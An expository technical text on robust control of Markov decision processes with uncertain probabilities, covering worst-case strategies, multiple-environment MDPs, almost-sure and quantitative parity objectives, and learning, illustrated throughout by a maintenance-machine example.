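Violations during learning do no harm in a simulator. On a real machine, no finite stretch of behaviour can violate an absolute liveness property, but a learner that explores forever can. If the machine has no action *service*, the only way to satisfy parity is to retire it. Differential Q-learning needs infinitely many updates of *slow* and *fast* to converge, so the learning run must return to work infinitely often. Even if the learned strategy is to retire the machine, the run that produced it violates parity. The 2018 strategy for almost-sure parity avoids this by exploring only within a good end component once it has chosen one.

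## From 2014: one strategy for a whole set of possible models

When the transition probabilities are unknown, a controller can choose the strategy with the best worst-case result across all models consistent with the available information. This is called a robust strategy, and it doesn't require learning the probabilities.

Suppose the owner of the maintenance machine knows only that x, the probability that *fast* succeeds, lies between 0.7 and 0.9. In the worst case *fast* earns about 0.538 per step. *Slow* always earns 0.6, so it is the robust choice.

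| Strategy | x = 0.7 | x = 0.8 | x = 0.9 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always *slow* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always *fast* | 0.538 | 0.667 | 0.818 | 0.538 |
| Learner with ever-longer phases | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.818 | 0.6 |

If x is 0.9, the robust choice loses 0.218 per step forever. As long as x stays fixed, the learner's long-run average is never lower than that of *slow*, and its worst case is the same, so an owner who cares only about that average has no reason to prefer *slow*. A robust strategy makes more sense if learning would take too long, if the first choice is irreversible, or if x can change.

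### When the probabilities can change

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) distinguishes static uncertainty, where the environment's probabilities are fixed, from dynamic uncertainty, where they can change at every step within the allowed set. The usual worst-case analysis assumes that an adversary chooses the new probabilities at each step.

Such an adversary can mislead a learner. The forgetful controller for the machine tests *fast* 1,000 times, plays the action that looks better for 100,000 steps, and starts again. If the adversary sets x to 0.9 during the tests and 0.7 afterwards, the controller keeps choosing *fast* and earns about 0.54 per step, less than it would earn with *slow*.

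A simple check prevents this. While the controller exploits *fast*, it adds up its rewards over each block of 1,000 steps. If a block earns less than 600, it plays *slow* for the rest of the cycle. A cycle can then waste at most 2,000 steps on tests and 1,000 on a bad block, so it averages at least

0.6 · 99,000/102,000 ≈ 0.58,

however x changes. If x stays at 0.9, a block almost never earns less than 600, and the controller still averages about 0.818. In this machine, at least, a controller can learn and still be nearly as safe as with *slow*.

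### A few candidate models

Sometimes the owner can list the possible models. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2018; first version 2014) studies a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions. One of them is the true model throughout, but the controller doesn't know which. The motivating example is a treatment guideline that must work for two populations of patients, even if doctors cannot tell which population a patient belongs to.

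Suppose the machine has either x = 0.7 or x = 0.9. The controller can play *fast* 150 times and guess 0.9 if more than 80 percent of the attempts succeed. By Hoeffding's inequality, it guesses wrong with probability at most 5 percent. These 150 attempts are enough because the controller only has to tell two models apart, not estimate every probability precisely.

Raskin and Sankur generalise this with *double end components*, sets of states and actions that form an end component in both models. The controller can stay inside one and sample for any length of time. If some action there has different probabilities in the two models, the controller can identify the true model with any desired confidence below 100 percent.

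If the supports differ, a single observation can rule out a model. Suppose the bolt may be rusted solid, so that *service* succeeds with probability 0.5 in one model and never in the other. The controller attempts *service* ten times at the start. One success rules out the rusted model, and the controller can then use any strategy that satisfies parity almost surely. If all ten attempts fail, it retires the machine. Parity holds with probability 1 in both models, and if the bolt is sound, the controller retires the machine needlessly with probability 1/1,024.

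*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between certainty and high confidence with two card games. In both, the player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like, then must name a card.

- In the first game, one card is missing from a standard deck of 52. The player waits until all the other 51 have appeared, which takes about 230 draws on average, and then names the missing one. This wins with probability 1.
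- In the second game, the deck has an extra copy of one card. The player can name the card that has appeared most often, but it may be the wrong one after any finite number of draws. The player can win with any probability below 1, but not with probability 1.

For parity in a single known MDP, this difference does not exist.

For two candidate models, polynomial-time algorithms decide whether one strategy can satisfy parity in both with probability 1, and whether the probability in both can be made arbitrarily close to 1. When the number of models is not fixed, both problems are PSPACE-complete. They are hard partly because the controller may have to remember which models are still possible, and k models have 2ᵏ subsets. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues show that the second problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of models is fixed.

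Lower probabilities are harder to handle. Deciding whether a strategy can achieve given probabilities in two models is NP-hard, even when the only cycles are self-loops. The controller may also need to randomise. If the left door is right in one model and the right door is right in the other, only a fair coin toss gives a one-half chance of choosing correctly in both.

### Sets of distributions around an estimate

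Data usually give a range for each probability rather than a list of models. A robust MDP therefore assigns each state-action pair a set of possible distributions over next states. Most of the literature assumes that these sets are rectangular, meaning that the environment can choose a distribution from each set independently of the others.

This assumption can discard useful knowledge. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which a controller repeatedly chooses between two buttons. One button leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the two possible models differ only in which button is good. The best memoryless strategy tosses a coin each time. A controller with memory sees the result of its first press and chooses correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the coin-tossing strategy earns 2.37 in total and the controller with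 memory earns 4.29, whichever model is true.

If the environment could choose independently for each button, it could make both bad, and every strategy would earn 0. This is why Raskin and Sankur reject independent choices at each step. Allowing them would discard what the controller has observed and make the guarantees too pessimistic.

Rectangular sets make the problem tractable. For general sets, even computing the worst case of one fixed strategy can be NP-hard. For rectangular sets and discounted rewards, Grand-Clément shows that a memoryless strategy is optimal, and that its worst case is the same whether the environment changes the probabilities or keeps them fixed. The forgetful controller is not a counterexample, because it has memory.

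For mean payoff, *Solving Long-run Average Reward Robust MDPs via Stochastic Games* (2023) turns the robust problem into a finite game if each set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. After the controller picks an action, an opponent picks a corner of that action's set, and the next state is drawn from that distribution. Corners are enough because every other distribution in the set is a mixture of them. For *fast*, the corners are x = 0.7 and x = 0.9. Deciding whether the controller can guarantee a given mean payoff is in NP ∩ coNP, and the paper gives a practical policy iteration algorithm.

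Both players in such a game have optimal memoryless strategies. Some fixed model is therefore as bad for the controller as any changing one. Learning cannot improve the worst case, but it can improve the result in the other models. In the machine, this worst model is x = 0.7, where no strategy earns more than 0.6.

### Parity with probability 1, and probabilities that may be zero

Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, determine from which states a controller can satisfy parity with probability 1 against an adversary who may change the probabilities at every step. Their algorithm needs only the answers to two kinds of yes-or-no question about a state s and a set of states B:

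- Does the controller have an action at s that leads to B with positive probability, whichever allowed distribution the adversary picks?
- Can the adversary answer every action at s with a distribution that leads to B with positive probability?

If the probability p that *service* succeeds in the machine lies between 0.2 and 0.9, each attempt has at least a 0.2 chance of reaching the service state, so repeated attempts eventually succeed with probability 1. If p can range from 0 to 0.9, the adversary can choose 0 every time. The controller must then retire the machine to guarantee parity with probability 1, so the best payoff it can guarantee is 0.

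The sets must also include their own limits. Suppose p could be any positive number up to 0.9, so the set leaves out its limit 0. The adversary could choose 1/4 for the first attempt, 1/8 for the second, and so on. Each attempt would have a positive chance of success, but the probability that they all fail would be about 58 percent.

Many papers avoid these cases by requiring all allowed distributions to have the same support. He and Parker do this by giving each possible transition a positive lower bound, a requirement they describe as standard. Robust almost-sure parity is then no harder than ordinary almost-sure parity, since only the transition graph matters. The 2025 algorithm is needed when the support is uncertain, which can easily happen with estimates. For example, after ten failed attempts at *service*, an ordinary confidence interval for p includes 0. A controller that knows π_min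 can cut the interval off at π_min.

The algorithm finds the states from which parity is possible by recursion, like Zielonka's algorithm for parity games. The number of questions grows like |Q|^(d+2), where d is the largest priority, and a refined version reduces the exponent to one proportional to log d. If the controller can satisfy parity with probability 1, it can do so with a deterministic memoryless strategy.

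Asadi and colleagues first tested their method on the simpler task of reaching a target, with a limit of 60 seconds. On the 288 problems that the 2023 mean-payoff algorithm could also handle in principle, their method solved 283 and the older algorithm solved 81. For parity, the basic version of their method solved all 135 test problems. The refined version solved 120, even though it has a better theoretical bound.

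### The exact probability of satisfying parity

When no strategy satisfies parity with probability 1, the controller can still aim for the highest probability it can guarantee. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute this probability exactly for sets of models described by linear inequalities. Both the controller and the adversary again have optimal deterministic memoryless strategies.

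The algorithm first fixes a memoryless strategy for the controller. This leaves a robust Markov chain, in which only the adversary still has choices, so the meaning of an end component changes. In an ordinary MDP, an end component is a set of states in which the controller can keep the run whatever the random outcomes. In a robust Markov chain, it is a set in which the adversary can keep the run. Each state has at least one allowed distribution that gives probability only to states in the set, and by choosing such distributions the adversary can get from every state in the set to every other.

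Suppose the controller attempts *service* at every visit to work. If p may be 0, the adversary can make every attempt fail, so the state work is an end component by itself. Its only priority is 1, so the adversary can violate parity with probability 1. If p is at least 0.2, the only end component consists of work and service together, and its smallest priority is 0.

In general, the algorithm looks for end components whose smallest priority is odd. The search works like the one for good end components in an ordinary MDP, with odd and even swapped. The adversary does best by driving the run into one of these components, so the probability of satisfying parity is the lowest probability of avoiding them that the adversary can force.

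A linear programme computes this number. For example, suppose an owner keeps trying to sell a machine. Each attempt leads to a sale with probability between 0.5 and 0.7, wrecks the machine with probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and otherwise changes nothing. A sale satisfies the specification and a wreck violates it. Let v be the expected number of attempts, and let s, w and u be the expected numbers of sales, wrecks and attempts that change nothing. The programme is to minimise s subject to

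v = 1 + u, s + w + u = v, 0.5v ≤ s ≤ 0.7v, 0.1v ≤ w ≤ 0.2v.

The answer is s = 0.5/0.7, about 0.714. The constraints are linear because the variables are expected counts. If the variables were v and the unknown probabilities, the constraints would contain products of variables.

This solves robust Markov chains in polynomial time. For a robust MDP, policy iteration repeatedly evaluates the current strategy in this way and then improves it. It first looks for an action whose worst-case value, computed one step ahead, is higher than the current value of the state. Even a bad strategy may leave no such action to find. For example, if the controller always plays *slow* at work and *return* when idle, every state of the machine has value 0, so no single change of action leads to a state with a higher value. The algorithm then uses the 2025 method to check, for each group of states with equal value,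 whether the controller can do better by changing several actions together. With p at least 0.2, it finds that repeated attempts at *service* satisfy parity with probability 1.

In theory, the algorithm can make as many as |A|^|Q| improvements, although Asadi and colleagues needed far fewer in practice. It uses only polynomial space. Deciding whether the guaranteed probability reaches a given threshold is in NP ∩ coNP and at least as hard as the same question for stochastic parity games. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves that robust models and stochastic games can be translated into each other, even if the controller sees only part of the state. With partial observation, almost-sure parity is undecidable.

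The main alternative to the new algorithm is to build the whole game, with one move for each corner of each set, but a set can have very many corners. If each probability may be off by the same small amount, the set for an action with three possible next states has at most six corners, while the set for an action with 20 can have 184,756.

In experiments on random models and on an inventory problem, where the number of next states grows with the model's size, the older method reached the 120-second time limit at a few hundred states. The new algorithm solved models about ten times as large, including inventory problems with about 1,200 states. On Frozen Lake, a grid world in which each move has at most three outcomes, the older method was about ten times faster and handled more than 10,000 states.

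### Parity and mean payoff together

None of these papers solves parity and mean payoff together for robust MDPs. Asadi and colleagues' 2026 review of related work lists results on average reward and on logical objectives, but none on the two combined.

The arguments used for known probabilities also cover one case here. Suppose the environment is a good end component, all allowed distributions have the same support, and all non-zero probabilities are at least π_min. The controller can repeatedly play a robust strategy for mean payoff for K steps and then act at random until it reaches the smallest priority. The earlier lower bound for random exploration still applies whatever the adversary does, so parity holds with probability 1. A large enough K makes the loss of payoff as small as desired.

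The controller works slowly for K steps and then attempts *service* until it succeeds. With x between 0.7 and 0.9 and p between 0.2 and 0.9, its long-run average reward per step is at least 0.6K/(K + 6), or 0.596 for K = 1,000, even if x and p keep changing within these ranges.

This argument fails if p can be 0, because the adversary can then prevent every service. The problem then becomes a stochastic game with both objectives. The translation into a game should still work, since it preserves the probabilities of runs, but the computation required would depend on the number of corners.

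A controller can also start with a robust strategy and recompute it as data narrow the sets. Asadi and colleagues name learning with sets estimated from samples as future work. One difficulty is that, in the machine example, a controller that starts with the robust choice *slow* never observes *fast*, so its range for x stays at 0.7 to 0.9. It has to test *fast* deliberately, even though *slow* is better in the worst case. If x is 0.9, about 330 tests are enough to rule out values below 0.75 with 95 percent probability, and the controller can then switch to *fast*.
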